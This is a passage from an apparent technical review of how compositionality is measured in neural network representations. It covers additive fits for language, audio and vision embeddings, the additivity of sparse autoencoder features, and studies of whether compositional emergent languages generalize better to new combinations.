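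Liu and Neubig compared six composition functions. Three are very simple: one adds the two part vectors, one copies the left vector, and one copies the right vector. The other three are adjustable: a linear function that gives each part a weight, an affine function that also adds a constant, and a small neural network. They fitted the adjustable functions on 90% of the phrases and tested them on others.

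They report the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual vectors, and an error ratio. The ratio divides the prediction's distance from the correct phrase by its distance from a random phrase, so it is 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 for a prediction equally far from both. The table gives both scores for three sets of vectors. RoBERTa and DeBERTa use the vector of a special token at the start of the input, while BERT uses the average over all tokens.

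| Composition function | RoBERTa cosine | RoBERTa error ratio | DeBERTa cosine | DeBERTa error ratio | BERT cosine | BERT error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the parts | 0.9994 | 0.42 | 0.9991 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Copy the left part | 0.9985 | 0.79 | 0.9976 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Copy the right part | 0.9994 | 0.30 | 0.9991 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| Affine | 0.9995 | 0.30 | 0.9997 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.21 |

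The cosine between RoBERTa's phrase vector and the prediction is 0.9985 even when the prediction uses only the left part of the phrase. The cause is anisotropy, the tendency of a pretrained model's vectors to lie in a narrow cone. RoBERTa's two scores for copying the left part imply that even a random phrase's vector has a cosine of about 0.998 with the prediction.

The scores are even less consistent for DeBERTa, where the affine function has the highest cosine of all six functions but also the worst error ratio, 0.94. This is probably because the constant lets its predictions stay near the middle of the cone, where they are close to every phrase.

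The error ratio corrects for the cone, but a low ratio still isn't evidence of composition. For RoBERTa and BERT, copying the right part does almost as well as the affine function, although a copy doesn't combine anything. The right part often contains most of an English phrase's words, as in "to" plus "be the enemy", so the two are nearly the same text. The margin by which the affine function beats the copy is better evidence. This margin is larger for GPT-2's averaged vectors, where the ratio is 0.35 for the affine function and 0.42 for the copy.

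Liu and Neubig also tested whether the phrases that fit poorly are the ones that people find idiomatic. They matched idioms such as "Devil's advocate" with ordinary phrases of the same grammatical form and similar frequency. Three annotators rated 1,001 phrases from 1 (not compositional) to 3 (fully compositional). Matching for frequency was necessary because more frequent compounds tend to have higher ratings in earlier datasets, including the one Andreas used. Frequency may therefore explain part of the −0.34 correlation that Andreas found.

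With frequency controlled, the correlations between the models' scores and the ratings ranged from −0.05 to 0.19, with RoBERTa's the highest. When the annotators judged that one part of a phrase contributed more to its meaning, the phrase's vector was closer to that part only 44 to 53% of the time, which is about chance. RoBERTa, for instance, placed "noble gas" closer to "noble" than to "gas". The affine function's errors are a poor guide to which phrases are idioms, even though it may predict the vectors well on average.

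### A cosine of 0.995 without additive structure

A cosine can be misleadingly high even when the additive fit captures none of the variation between pictures. Suppose a model gives the red circle and the blue square the vector (10, 1), and the red square and the blue circle the vector (10, −1). The first coordinate is always the same, and no sum of a colour vector and a shape vector can reproduce any of the variation in the second. The best additive fit predicts (10, 0) for every picture, which has a cosine of 0.995 with all four actual vectors.

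Leaving the blue square out of the fit helps only a little. A fit to the other three pictures predicts (10, −3) for it, while the actual vector is (10, 1). The predicted second coordinate has the wrong sign, but the cosine is still 0.92 because the first coordinate is much larger.

Mean-centring subtracts the average vector from every vector, which removes the part they share. The average here is (10, 0), so the prediction becomes (0, −3) and the actual vector becomes (0, 1). Their cosine is −1, the worst possible score.

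A permutation baseline, the score after shuffling the labels, also shows the problem. There are six distinct ways to assign the four vectors to the four pictures. Four of them are additive and have a held-out cosine of 1, while the other two have 0.92. The average is 0.97, so the actual code scores lower than shuffled labels do on average.

### Sentences, words and film viewers

*Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* combines held-out scoring with a permutation baseline. Its sentence data are 2,458 requests to automated assistants, each labeled with three or four of 47 concepts. For example, a request for an adventure film at a named cinema in Newark has the labels "location", "theater name" and "genre". The sentences contain 90 combinations of concepts, and the researchers averaged the vectors of all sentences with the same combination.

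They then removed one combination, fitted one vector per concept to the other 89, and added the vectors for the missing combination's concepts. They compared this sum with the actual average vector and repeated this for every combination. For the baseline, they shuffled the concept labels among the combinations 100 times and repeated all the fits each time.

Besides cosine similarity, the researchers measured retrieval, which is how often the correct combination is among the five nearest to the prediction. They also propose a correction for cosine, the gain over the baseline as a share of the largest possible gain:

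corrected cosine = (real − shuffled) / (1 − shuffled)

| Model | Cosine | Cosine with shuffled labels | Corrected cosine | Retrieval | Retrieval with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.776 | 0.487 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 0.775 | 0.494 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.936 | 0.815 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.05 |

All three models clearly beat the baseline, so the concepts contribute to the vectors in a partly additive way. Which model is the most additive is less clear, because the ranking depends on the metric. Llama has the highest cosine but the smallest gain over shuffled labels, 0.12 compared with 0.29 for SBERT. It also ranks first on the corrected cosine but last on retrieval.

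The parts in this test are also quite coarse. For example, "location" is a single part whether the sentence mentions Newark or Paris. Averaging about 27 sentences per combination cancels out much of the detail the labels omit, so the scores describe the averages better than they describe any individual sentence.

The researchers also followed the scores through SBERT's layers and through the training of BERT.

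| Network | Cosine | Cosine with shuffled labels | Corrected cosine | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT, layer 0 | 0.889 | 0.781 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| SBERT, layer 4 | 0.941 | 0.830 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| SBERT, layer 5 | 0.941 | 0.827 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| SBERT, layer 6 (last) | 0.776 | 0.487 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| BERT, untrained | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.02 | 0.44 |
| BERT, 20,000 steps | 0.879 | 0.772 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
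| BERT, 1,000,000 steps | 0.955 | 0.915 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| BERT, 2,000,000 steps | 0.954 | 0.909 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

At SBERT's last layer, the cosine falls from 0.94 to 0.78, which the paper describes as an abrupt drop in compositionality. But the baseline falls further, from 0.83 to 0.49, which suggests that the last layer mainly spreads the vectors out. Retrieval and the corrected cosine decline only moderately. The middle layers still seem the most additive. In *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, probes were also typically most successful in intermediate layers, although probes test only decodability.

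The untrained BERT has the highest cosine in the table, 0.9884, but it scores 0.9882 with shuffled labels, so the cosine reflects only how similar all its vectors are. The researchers conclude that these vectors do not capture conceptual relationships. However, retrieval is already 0.44, about ten times the baseline and as high as after a million training steps. Requests with the same concepts tend to share words, and even a random network gives somewhat similar vectors to inputs with similar words. An untrained model's vectors can therefore have additive structure that scores above the shuffled-label baseline.

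The corrected cosine jumps in the first 20,000 steps and then stays at about 0.5, and retrieval fluctuates without a clear trend. These scores don't support the paper's further conclusion that compositionality increases steadily during training.

The same method gave a weaker result for words. The researchers took 278 words with several suffixes, such as "weightily", and predicted their word2vec vectors from one vector per root and one per suffix. The held-out cosine was 0.44, higher than for any of the 100 shuffles, so the result is statistically significant. But the squared error was only 9% lower than the best shuffle's, which leaves most of the words' meaning unexplained.

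The strongest result came from a graph of film ratings. The researchers grouped the viewers' vectors into 14 combinations of gender and age. Adding a gender vector and an age vector predicted the average vector of a held-out group with a cosine similarity of 0.97, and the prediction was closest to the correct group 94% of the time. Each average covers about 430 viewers, which removes nearly all individual taste, so the result does not show that a person's vector can be predicted from their gender and age.

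Comparing differences between vectors also removes the shared component. If sentence vectors are additive, changing the subject from one occupation to another should shift the vector by the same amount whatever the rest of the sentence is. Zhang and McCoy tested this on their sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef". In ModernBERT, the shifts for matching pairs of sentences had an average cosine of 0.89 with one another, and their tensor product fit predicted the shifts with a cosine of 0.94. A narrow cone can't explain these numbers, because subtraction cancels whatever all sentences share. However, the sentences all follow one simple template.

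### Sounds

In *Do Audio Representations Compose Additively?*, Xue, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked whether a recording of a dog barking in traffic has a vector close to the sum of a dog vector and a traffic vector. They tested three pretrained models. HuBERT and Wav2Vec2 learned from speech, while CLAP learned to match many kinds of sound with text. The larger of their two datasets, FSD50K, had 39,680 clips with 1,289 combinations of labels. They averaged the vectors of clips with the same labels and predicted each held-out average from the others.

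They used five metrics:

- **Cosine similarity** compares the directions of the predicted and actual vectors.
- **Relative error** divides the size of the error by the size of the actual vectors.
- **Centered kernel alignment (CKA)** checks whether the predicted vectors have the same pattern of similarities among themselves as the actual ones, after mean-centring both.
- **KL divergence** turns each vector into a probability distribution and compares the distributions.
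- **Retrieval** is again how often the correct combination is among the five nearest.

Which model scores as more compositional depends on the metric. HuBERT has a higher cosine than CLAP (0.968 compared with 0.686) and a lower relative error (0.41 compared with 0.76). But CLAP has a higher CKA (0.579 compared with 0.042) and a higher retrieval score (0.43 compared with 0.06). Cosine and relative error both improve when a model's vectors share a large common component, which CKA removes. The best of 100 shuffles gave HuBERT a cosine of 0.957, so the labels accounted for very little of its score.

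KL divergence is lower for CLAP, but that doesn't show that its representations are more compositional. Shrinking all of a model's vectors makes the probability distributions nearly uniform and brings the divergence close to zero, whatever the vectors' structure. So KL divergence is useful only for comparing a model with its own baseline.

A permutation baseline is also easy to beat, because addition will score higher whenever clips with similar labels tend to have similar vectors, even if the vectors don't add. Xue and colleagues therefore introduced a stricter baseline, label overlap. It predicts the vector of a held-out combination by copying the vector of the training combination with the most similar labels, or by averaging training vectors with more weight on those with similar labels. They report whichever does better. For this comparison, they held out about 20% of the combinations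 in each of 20 random splits. Each cell in the table gives the score for addition, then for shuffled labels, then for label overlap.

| Model | Cosine | Relative error (lower is better) | CKA | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP | 0.67 / 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.78 / 1.03 / 0.81 | 0.60 / 0.21 / 0.52 | 0.57 / 0.04 / 0.52 |
| HuBERT | 0.96 / 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.42 / 0.43 / 0.25 | 0.05 / 0.01 / 0.17 | 0.08 / 0.04 / 0.14 |
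| Wav2Vec2 | 0.93 / 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.48 / 0.50 / 0.35 | 0.06 / 0.02 / 0.13 | 0.07 / 0.04 / 0.11 |

CLAP beats both baselines on every metric, which is good evidence of additive structure. But its advantage over label overlap is much smaller than its advantage over shuffled labels. For the two speech models, addition predicts the vectors worse than label overlap does.

The fitting method may partly explain the speech models' results. Clips in FSD50K have different numbers of labels, so if every vector contains the same large component and the fit has no separate constant, a sum of many parts can include too much of that component and a single part too little. Xue and colleagues used a constant only on their other dataset, CHiME-Home, which consists of four-second home recordings. HuBERT's CKA there was 0.48, compared with 0.59 for shuffled labels, so addition had no advantage on that metric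 either. CHiME-Home is a weaker test because each split holds out only about 13 combinations.

Xue and colleagues suggest that CLAP's training on text and varied sounds may explain its better scores, along with differences in architecture. A comparison of three models can't separate these explanations.

### Scenes with two objects

CLIP is a vision-language model that learns to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) studied its vectors for scenes with two objects, such as a red cube and a blue sphere. They estimated a vector for each object by averaging the vectors of all the scenes that contain it, and then checked whether the sum of two object vectors reproduces the scene's vector.

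Their main score is R², the share of the variation around the average vector that the sums explain, so a component common to all scenes can't raise it. For captions, R² was 0.90 for CLIP and 0.47 for an untrained model with random weights. On one set of images, it was 0.75 for CLIP, 0.78 for DINOv2 (a vision model trained without captions) and 0.47 for the untrained model. CLIP and DINOv2 are clearly more additive than the untrained model, but nearly half of the variation is additive even without training. As with the untrained BERT, an R² of 0.5 would therefore be poor evidence that training produced additive structure.

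Uselis and colleagues also edited the scene vectors, subtracting one object's vector and adding another's. The result was usually closest to the vector of the intended new scene. For CLIP, this was true in 86 to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset.

The results depend on where the part vectors come from. When Uselis and colleagues took them from captions of single objects, a probe recognized the edited captions with an accuracy of 0.69, compared with 0.99 when the vectors were averages over scenes. *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026) reports a related failure. CLIP's text vectors for individual objects were very good for finding fine-grained attributes, but averaging several of them into one search query lowered the share of correct results in the top ten to 0.094, from 0.230 for ordinary CLIP.

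Additivity over objects also doesn't show that each object's vector depends on its colour and shape in a regular way. If an object's vector were just a colour vector plus a shape vector, a red cube with a blue sphere would get the same total as a blue cube with a red sphere. CLIP gives the two scenes different vectors, so its object vectors must also depend on how colour and shape interact. Uselis and colleagues found that a small neural network could not learn to predict CLIP's object vectors from their attributes, which suggests that the interaction differs from one combination to the next.

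### Do the effects of parts add up?

The studies so far use a geometric criterion, testing whether a vector is close to a sum of part vectors. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) applies a behavioural criterion to features from sparse autoencoders. It tests whether the parts' effects on the model's output add up.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to express a model's internal vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. These dictionary vectors are called features, and researchers often find that they correspond to recognizable concepts. The SAE's design makes the features add up to the internal vector, apart from a small reconstruction error, but their effects on the output may not add up because the vector still passes through the rest of the model.

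Suppose a later unit responds with 1 when the features for "red" and "circle" are both present, and with 0 otherwise.

| Features kept | Output | Best additive fit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 |
| Red | 0 | 0.25 |
| Circle | 0 | 0.25 |
| Both | 1 | 0.75 |

The internal vector is an exact sum in all four cases, so the error on a geometric measure is zero. But the right outputs can't be written as the sum of a "red" effect and a "circle" effect.

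Ma and colleagues measure this with two statistics. For each prompt, they take the 16 most active features, keep a random subset S, remove the others, and record an output g(S). In a test of subject-verb agreement, for example, g(S) is the amount by which the model prefers the correct verb form. The first-order model gives each feature a fixed effect:

g(S) ≈ θ_0 + Σ_i θ_i, summing over the features i in S

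The SAE Additivity Residual, SAR_1, is the share of the variance in g that the best model of this kind leaves unexplained. SAR_2 is the same quantity after adding a term for every pair of features that are both present. The pairwise share is the proportion of the first residual that the pairs explain:

ρ_2 = (SAR_1 − SAR_2) / SAR_1

In the red circle example, the variance of the output is 0.1875 and the variance of the errors is 0.0625, so SAR_1 is one third. With only two features, the pair explains all the remaining variance, so ρ_2 is 1.

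Sixteen features have 65,536 subsets, so Ma and colleagues sampled 384 for each prompt. They fitted the effects on 256 of these and computed the residuals on the other 128. The main tests covered six behaviours in three language models, Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B. The median SAR_1 was between 0.015 and 0.082, so individual effects explained at least about 92% of the variance in a typical prompt. Pairs usually explained much of the rest. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral, for example, ρ_2 was 0.87.

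These numbers need a baseline too, because the rest of the model might respond additively to any set of parts. Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 feature contributions with random rotations of them. The new parts span the same space and add up to the same total, but each one mixes several features. The SAE features had a lower median SAR_1 than the rotated parts in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour, though the size of the gap varied.

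| Model | Behaviour | SAR_1, SAE features | SAR_1, random rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Subject-verb agreement | 0.022 | 0.120 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Comparing numbers | 0.063 | 0.178 |
| Gemma-3 4B | Subject-verb agreement | 0.033 | 0.076 |
| Gemma-3 4B | Identifying the indirect object | 0.021 | 0.024 |
| Mistral-7B | Comparing numbers | 0.065 | 0.066 |

The comparison shows that the choice of parts matters, but the result has more than one possible explanation. If the output depends on a single feature, that feature's effect is additive however nonlinear the rest of the model is, because the feature is either present or absent. A rotation spreads that effect over many parts, which then interact. SAEs may therefore have lower residuals because they concentrate a behaviour in a few features, rather than because many features combine in a regular way.

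A behavioural score depends on the representation, but also on the rest of the model and the strength of the intervention. SAR_1 is exactly zero if the rest of the model is linear over the vectors tested. It fell from early to late layers in eight of nine comparisons, and so did the score for random rotations, partly because later vectors pass through fewer layers before the output. When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each contribution, SAR_1 fell in eight of nine settings, as expected, because any smooth function is nearly linear over small changes.

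The two criteria can also give different results in the other direction, as when errors in Zhang and McCoy's tensor product fits did not affect the decoders' output. Ma and colleagues found a similar gap when they compared six SAEs for one model. An SAE's accuracy in reconstructing the internal vectors was almost unrelated to how often the first-order model wrongly predicted whether a change would raise or lower the output. SAR_1 correlated with the frequency of those mistakes at between 0.27 and 0.43.

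Additivity was much weaker when Ma and colleagues added features to change a model's behaviour (steering). They tested 1,024 combinations of 16 published steering directions for Llama-3.1 8B on 1,400 exam questions. SAR_1 was 0.64, so individual effects explained only about a third of the variance in accuracy. Adding pairwise effects reduced the residual to 0.39 overall but made predictions worse in some subjects. In law, the residual rose from 0.77 to 0.93, probably because the pairwise model's 137 coefficients partly fitted noise in the scores on 100 questions.

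## Do codes with higher scores generalize better to new combinations?

A code's compositionality score could be related to how well it generalizes to new combinations of familiar parts in three ways. A high score could be necessary for generalization, meaning no low-scoring code generalizes. It could be sufficient, meaning every high-scoring code does. Or the two could only correlate, meaning codes with higher scores tend to generalize better. One clear counterexample refutes either of the first two claims. A correlation is harder to rule out, because an experiment can miss it if all the codes score about the same or nearly all of them generalize well.

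Most of the evidence comes from emergent languages, because researchers can train hundreds of pairs of networks on the same game and compare the codes they develop.

### The gap between training and test

Andreas trained 100 speaker-listener pairs from random starting points. The speaker described two objects with two attributes each, and the listener earned a reward for reconstructing them, with partial credit for partly correct answers. Andreas held out a third of the possible object pairs from training, then compared each language's tree reconstruction error (TRE) with the gap between the reward in training and the reward on the held-out pairs.

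Languages with lower TRE had smaller gaps (r = 0.50), as is usually expected, but they also earned less reward (r = 0.57), largely because many of them came from the trivial strategies mentioned earlier, such as always sending the same message. A pair using one of these strategies has learned almost nothing, so its gap is close to zero.

Trivial codes don't fully explain this result. Among pairs that earned more than 0.5 on held-out objects, TRE still correlated with the gap (r = 0.6) and with reward (r = 0.38), so the more compositional languages tended to have smaller gaps but lower rewards. Whether they generalized better depends on which criterion is used. For example, a pair that earns 0.6 in both training and the test has no gap, but it does worse on new objects than a pair that earns 0.9 in training and 0.7 in the test.

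Andreas also looked for languages that generalized about equally well despite different TREs. Agents earned 0.78 in training and 0.61 in the test with a language whose TRE was 4.30, and 0.75 and 0.59 with one whose TRE was 2.96. Neither language was very good. For example, the one with the higher TRE used "oopp" both for a red circle with a blue circle and for a red circle with a blue square, so no listener could have told them apart.

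### A search across 141 games

Chaabouni and colleagues tested the link on a much larger scale. They varied the number of attributes from 2 to 4, the number of values per attribute from 4 to 100, and the length and vocabulary of the messages. They usually trained 10 pairs per setting, held out 10% of the objects, and kept only pairs that had learned the training objects almost perfectly.

Test accuracy rose with the number of possible objects (rank correlation 0.86). It was 0 with two attributes of ten values each, but many pairs of agents generalized almost perfectly when each attribute had 100 values. To separate the effect of variety from that of the amount of data, the researchers drew 10,000 objects from spaces of different sizes and trained on 90% of them each time.

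| Values per attribute | Average training partners per value | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 92.7% |
| 140 | 64 | 66.7% |
| 200 | 45 | 22.8% |

The networks generalized much better when each value had appeared with many different partners, even though the number of training objects stayed the same.

Compositionality scores rarely correlated significantly with generalization. Within each setting, Chaabouni and colleagues correlated test accuracy with topographic similarity (topsim), positional disentanglement (posdis) and bag-of-symbols disentanglement (bosdis). At least one correlation was significant (p < 0.01) in 4 of 141 settings. With three measures per setting, chance alone would produce about four.

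However, this search can easily miss a moderate correlation. With ten runs, a correlation must be nearly 0.8 to reach p < 0.01, and a true correlation of 0.5 would reach that threshold only about one time in ten. Generalizing languages also appeared only in games with at least 625 possible objects. Five of the eleven combinations of attributes and values had fewer, so in those games there was little success for any score to predict. The result is good evidence against a very strong link in most of the larger games, but not against a moderate one.

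The evidence that a language can generalize without a high score is much stronger. Chaabouni and colleagues examined a game with two attributes of 100 values each, three-symbol messages and a vocabulary of 100. Among the languages with more than 98% test accuracy, posdis ranged from 0.02 to 0.72, bosdis from 0.03 to 0.4 and topsim from 0.11 to 0.64.

To test whether a high score is sufficient for generalization, the paper pooled the languages from all the games and checked how many of those scoring above 0.5 on each measure had more than 80% test accuracy. The share was 90% for posdis, 50% for bosdis and 11% for topsim. The paper concludes that high posdis is sufficient for generalization, although one in ten of the high-posdis languages did not pass the 80% threshold.

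Pooling games of different sizes makes these shares hard to interpret, because game size strongly affects accuracy. Topsim and bosdis tend to be higher when there are fewer possible messages, and only small games could use the smallest sets of messages. Many languages with high topsim may therefore come from games in which hardly any pair generalized, which could explain the 0.11. Judging the 0.90 would also require the share among languages with low posdis in the same games.

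Keeping only the pairs that succeed in training may also hide a link between score and generalization. If irregular languages are harder to learn, more of them will be excluded, and those that remain will be unusually easy to learn. The filter is still reasonable, since we learn little from testing a pair on new objects if it can't describe familiar ones. But the conclusion then applies only to languages that networks have learned.

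### How an entangled language can work

Chaabouni and colleagues compared two languages that generalized equally well, with over 99% test accuracy, but had posdis scores of 0.70 and 0.05. In the higher-scoring language, the third symbol mostly gave the first attribute, the second symbol mostly gave the second attribute, and the first symbol resolved the remaining ambiguities. They call this pattern "leaky disentanglement".

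To find out what each symbol contributed, they shuffled the symbols in one position across all the messages and gave the altered messages to the trained Receiver. The table shows how often the Receiver still identified each attribute.

| Shuffled position | Posdis 0.70: first attribute | Posdis 0.70: second attribute | Posdis 0.05: first attribute | Posdis 0.05: second attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
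| First | 89% | 69% | 31% | 18% |
| Second | 100% | 3% | 30% | 25% |
| Third | 1% | 100% | 15% | 20% |

In the language with the higher score, shuffling the second or third position destroys the information about one attribute and leaves the other intact. The first position matters because the second and third use only 96 and 98 different symbols, too few to give each of the 100 values its own. Some symbols therefore stand for more than one value, and the first position carries more information about an attribute when its usual symbol is ambiguous.

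In the low-scoring language, shuffling any position makes the Receiver worse at identifying both attributes. The Receiver has to combine all three symbols to identify either one, yet it does so correctly for almost every new object. The posdis score is low because the language spreads each attribute over the whole message, not because it arranges slots in a slightly unusual way that posdis fails to measure.

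### New listeners

The original Receiver has an advantage because it developed the code with Sender, so Chaabouni and colleagues also tested how well other networks could learn the languages. They ran 30 games with two attributes of 100 values each, selected the pairs with at least 80% test accuracy, and stopped training Sender. They then trained three new Receivers on each language and measured their learning speed and their accuracy on new objects.

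The table gives the rank correlations with posdis for the three-symbol game described above. GRUs are recurrent networks, and the number is the size of their hidden layer. The feed-forward network reads the whole message at once.

| New Receiver | Learning speed | Accuracy on new objects |
|---|---|---|
| GRU, 500 units (same as the original) | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| GRU, 50 units | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Feed-forward, 500 units | 0.35 | 0.50 |

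The correlations for bosdis and topsim were within 0.03 of these. They were also mostly positive in games with other message lengths and vocabularies, but few were significant when messages had twelve symbols from a vocabulary of 50. Each correlation was computed from at most 30 languages, but the results differ sharply from the earlier null result. A score can be a good predictor of how well a newcomer will learn a language even if it poorly predicts how well the original pair generalizes.

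Other work also supports the idea that structured languages help learners generalize. *What makes a language easy to deep-learn?* (2023) trained recurrent networks on artificial languages that varied in structure. The languages came from an experiment with people, and the networks saw the same examples in the same order. The paper also tested GPT-3.5, a large language model. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024), a review of this field, reports that the networks could eventually learn all the languages, but more structured ones led to better and more human-like generalization. Because the experimenters chose the languages, their structure can't simply be a by-product of a pair of networks that happened to train well.

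Posdis and bosdis may not be general measures of how easy a language is to understand. *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025) translated emergent messages about images into natural language, and both scores correlated negatively with standard measures of translation quality. This doesn't contradict the results for new Receivers, because translation is a different problem from learning to identify objects.

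### Which task the listener has to do

In all these games, the listener succeeds by recovering the attributes or objects that the speaker described. Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, changed what the listener had to output. They wrote two languages by hand for objects with two attributes, each with 31 possible values. One language uses a separate symbol for each attribute. The other, like the entangled protocol described earlier, uses one symbol for the difference between the two attribute values and one for their sum, both modulo 31.

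The researchers trained new receivers on four-fifths of the objects and tested them on the rest. One task was to output the attributes, and another was to output their difference and sum. The table gives test accuracy for an LSTM, a type of recurrent network.

| Language | Task: attributes | Task: difference and sum |
|---|---|---|
| One symbol per attribute | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| Difference and sum | 0.08 | 0.97 |

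The LSTM also learned faster when the language matched the task, needing about 5 epochs (passes through the training data) instead of about 20. In a third task, the receiver had to output combinations of the attributes that neither language provided directly, and test accuracy was 0 with both languages.

A language with a perfect posdis can therefore fail almost completely on new combinations. But the comparison depends on which parts count as primitives. If the receiver has to output the difference and the sum, the second language has one symbol for each part of the answer, so it would get a perfect posdis if we scored it against the outputs. In *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages* (2022), Auersperger and Pecina accept that no code is best for every task, but argue that the factors behind everyday experience recur in many situations and matter for many tasks. Languages tend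 to have a word for "water", for example, but not for "water and the wind is blowing".

Kharitonov and Baroni also tested a case in which they expected mixing the parts to do no harm. Their sender described points on a plane by two coordinates, either in the original axes or in axes rotated by 45 degrees, and the receiver had to output the original coordinates. They expected the receiver to cope with both languages because it ends in a linear layer, which can compensate for a rotation. It did learn and generalize about equally well from both. A low disentanglement score therefore predicts difficulty only if the receiver can't easily undo the mixing.

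### When the listener overfits

Rita and colleagues found a strong link between topsim and generalization in a game with six attributes of ten values each. The training set contained 4,000 of the million possible objects. When speaker and listener trained together throughout, as is usual, the speaker quickly learned to give different objects different messages, even outside the training set. Meanwhile the listener overfitted, as it kept improving on the training messages but became worse at interpreting new ones.

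To control this, they reset the listener after every change to the speaker and retrained it for a fixed number of steps. With fewer than 50 steps, the listener learned too little. With 50 to 250 steps, training and test accuracy were both close to their best, and with more than 250, test accuracy collapsed. Topsim rose and fell in the same pattern. They also tried stopping the listener's training when its accuracy on separate validation objects stopped improving, and standard ways to limit overfitting, such as penalizing large weights (weight decay).

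| Treatment of the listener | Accuracy on new objects | Topsim |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint training | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Dropout | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| Weight decay | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| Weight decay, without layer normalization | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Reset, with early stopping | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| Reset, with the best number of steps | 0.95 | 0.42 |

Rita and colleagues suggest that earlier work found no correlation because ordinary training produces only a narrow range of scores. A narrow range can hide a correlation. If two quantities have a correlation of 0.8 over all languages, we should expect a correlation of about 0.32 in an experiment that includes only languages whose scores vary a quarter as much.

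This explanation fits their game, where topsim under ordinary training was 0.22 with a standard deviation of 0.02. It fits Chaabouni and colleagues' game less well, because topsim there ranged from 0.11 to 0.64 even among the most accurate languages. A ceiling on accuracy is a more likely problem in that game. If most languages succeed on nearly all new objects, their accuracies differ too little to correlate strongly with anything.

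The two experiments also measure different things. Rita and colleagues tested each language with a new listener, so their result is similar to that of the transmission experiment, where Chaabouni and colleagues also found strong correlations. The two papers therefore conflict less than they seem to. However, the changes to the listener could have improved topsim and accuracy separately, so the experiment does not show that raising topsim another way would improve generalization.

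*Information Structure in Mappings* reports that languages with less of the variation that lowers topsim, such as synonyms and flexible word order, generalize better early in training. The link fades as most languages become regular enough to generalize well. This suggests a ceiling effect, so measuring languages only at the end of training would miss the earlier link.

### A harder test

With 100 values per attribute and a random 90/10 split, each value appears in training with about 90 of its 100 possible partners. Auersperger and Pecina argue that this test is too easy to reveal the benefits of compositionality. They used the same game but made one value, 0, rare. The networks trained on 90% of the pairs without a 0 and only three pairs with one: (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The harder test used all the remaining pairs with a 0.

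They trained 20 pairs with the original architecture and 20 with one that uses a form of attention and had done well on other tests of compositional generalization.

| Architecture | Accuracy, ordinary test | Accuracy, rare value | Posdis | Bosdis | Topsim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| With attention | 0.98 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.83 |

No run with a low posdis or topsim succeeded on the rare value, but many runs with high scores also failed. Auersperger and Pecina conclude that compositionality is necessary but not sufficient for good generalization, the opposite of what Chaabouni and colleagues found. Bosdis is an exception, since it was much higher for the architecture that always failed.

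The ordinary test did not show a large difference between the networks. But the evidence that high scores are necessary for generalization is weaker than it looks, because the architecture also affects generalization on its own. In a separate experiment, Auersperger and Pecina gave each network perfectly regular, handwritten messages. On the rare value, the original receiver averaged 0.44 and the receiver with attention averaged 1.00. The original networks would therefore have struggled with the rare value even if their language had been ideal. All the successful runs used attention, so their high scores may partly reflect the architecture.

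The test data also affect the scores. Auersperger and Pecina computed them on the pairs in which exactly one attribute has the rare value, 0, so each attribute gives some information about the other. A perfect code with one slot per attribute would have a posdis of only 0.77 on these pairs, so the average of 0.71 for the networks with attention is closer to perfect than it seems.

Their test also partly measures how well networks learn from very few examples. When a pair contained 0, the networks mostly handled the other value correctly but replaced 0 with a different value, often the same one each time. Accuracy tended to be near 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether a pair of networks could handle 0 in neither position, one position or both. A code may combine its parts regularly and still fail this test if the network has not learned a reliable symbol for 0.

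### Images

The link that Rita and colleagues found for lists of attributes disappeared when the networks communicated about photographs. The listener had to pick the right image out of 1,000. The photographs were faces from CelebA and more varied images from ImageNet. The table shows the results for the smallest training sets. Topsim compares messages with the image features that the speaker received.

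| Photographs | Listener | Accuracy on new images | Topsim |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Ordinary training | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary training | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| ImageNet | Early stopping | 0.64 | 0.20 |

On CelebA, accuracy rose by 30 percentage points while topsim hardly changed. Measuring the distance between faces by their labelled attributes still gave the same topsim, 0.15, with either listener. Rita and colleagues conclude that topsim does not capture the structure of these languages, which is plausible because it is hard to choose a distance between photographs. The test also used new photographs without holding specific combinations of attributes out of training, so it doesn't isolate compositional generalization.

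In *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning*, Xu, Niethammer and Raffel (2022) tested representations on held-out combinations of factors. They used two sets of images with known factors. One contains 184,320 images from dSprites, which show simple shapes that vary in five factors, including scale and position. The other, MPI3D-Real, contains 1,036,800 photographs of objects on a robot arm that vary in seven factors. They trained networks to reconstruct unlabelled images covering 10% of the combinations. With the networks fixed, they then fitted linear readouts to predict the factors from the representations, typically using only 500 labelled images. They tested the readouts on the other 90%, which were new to both the networks and the readouts.

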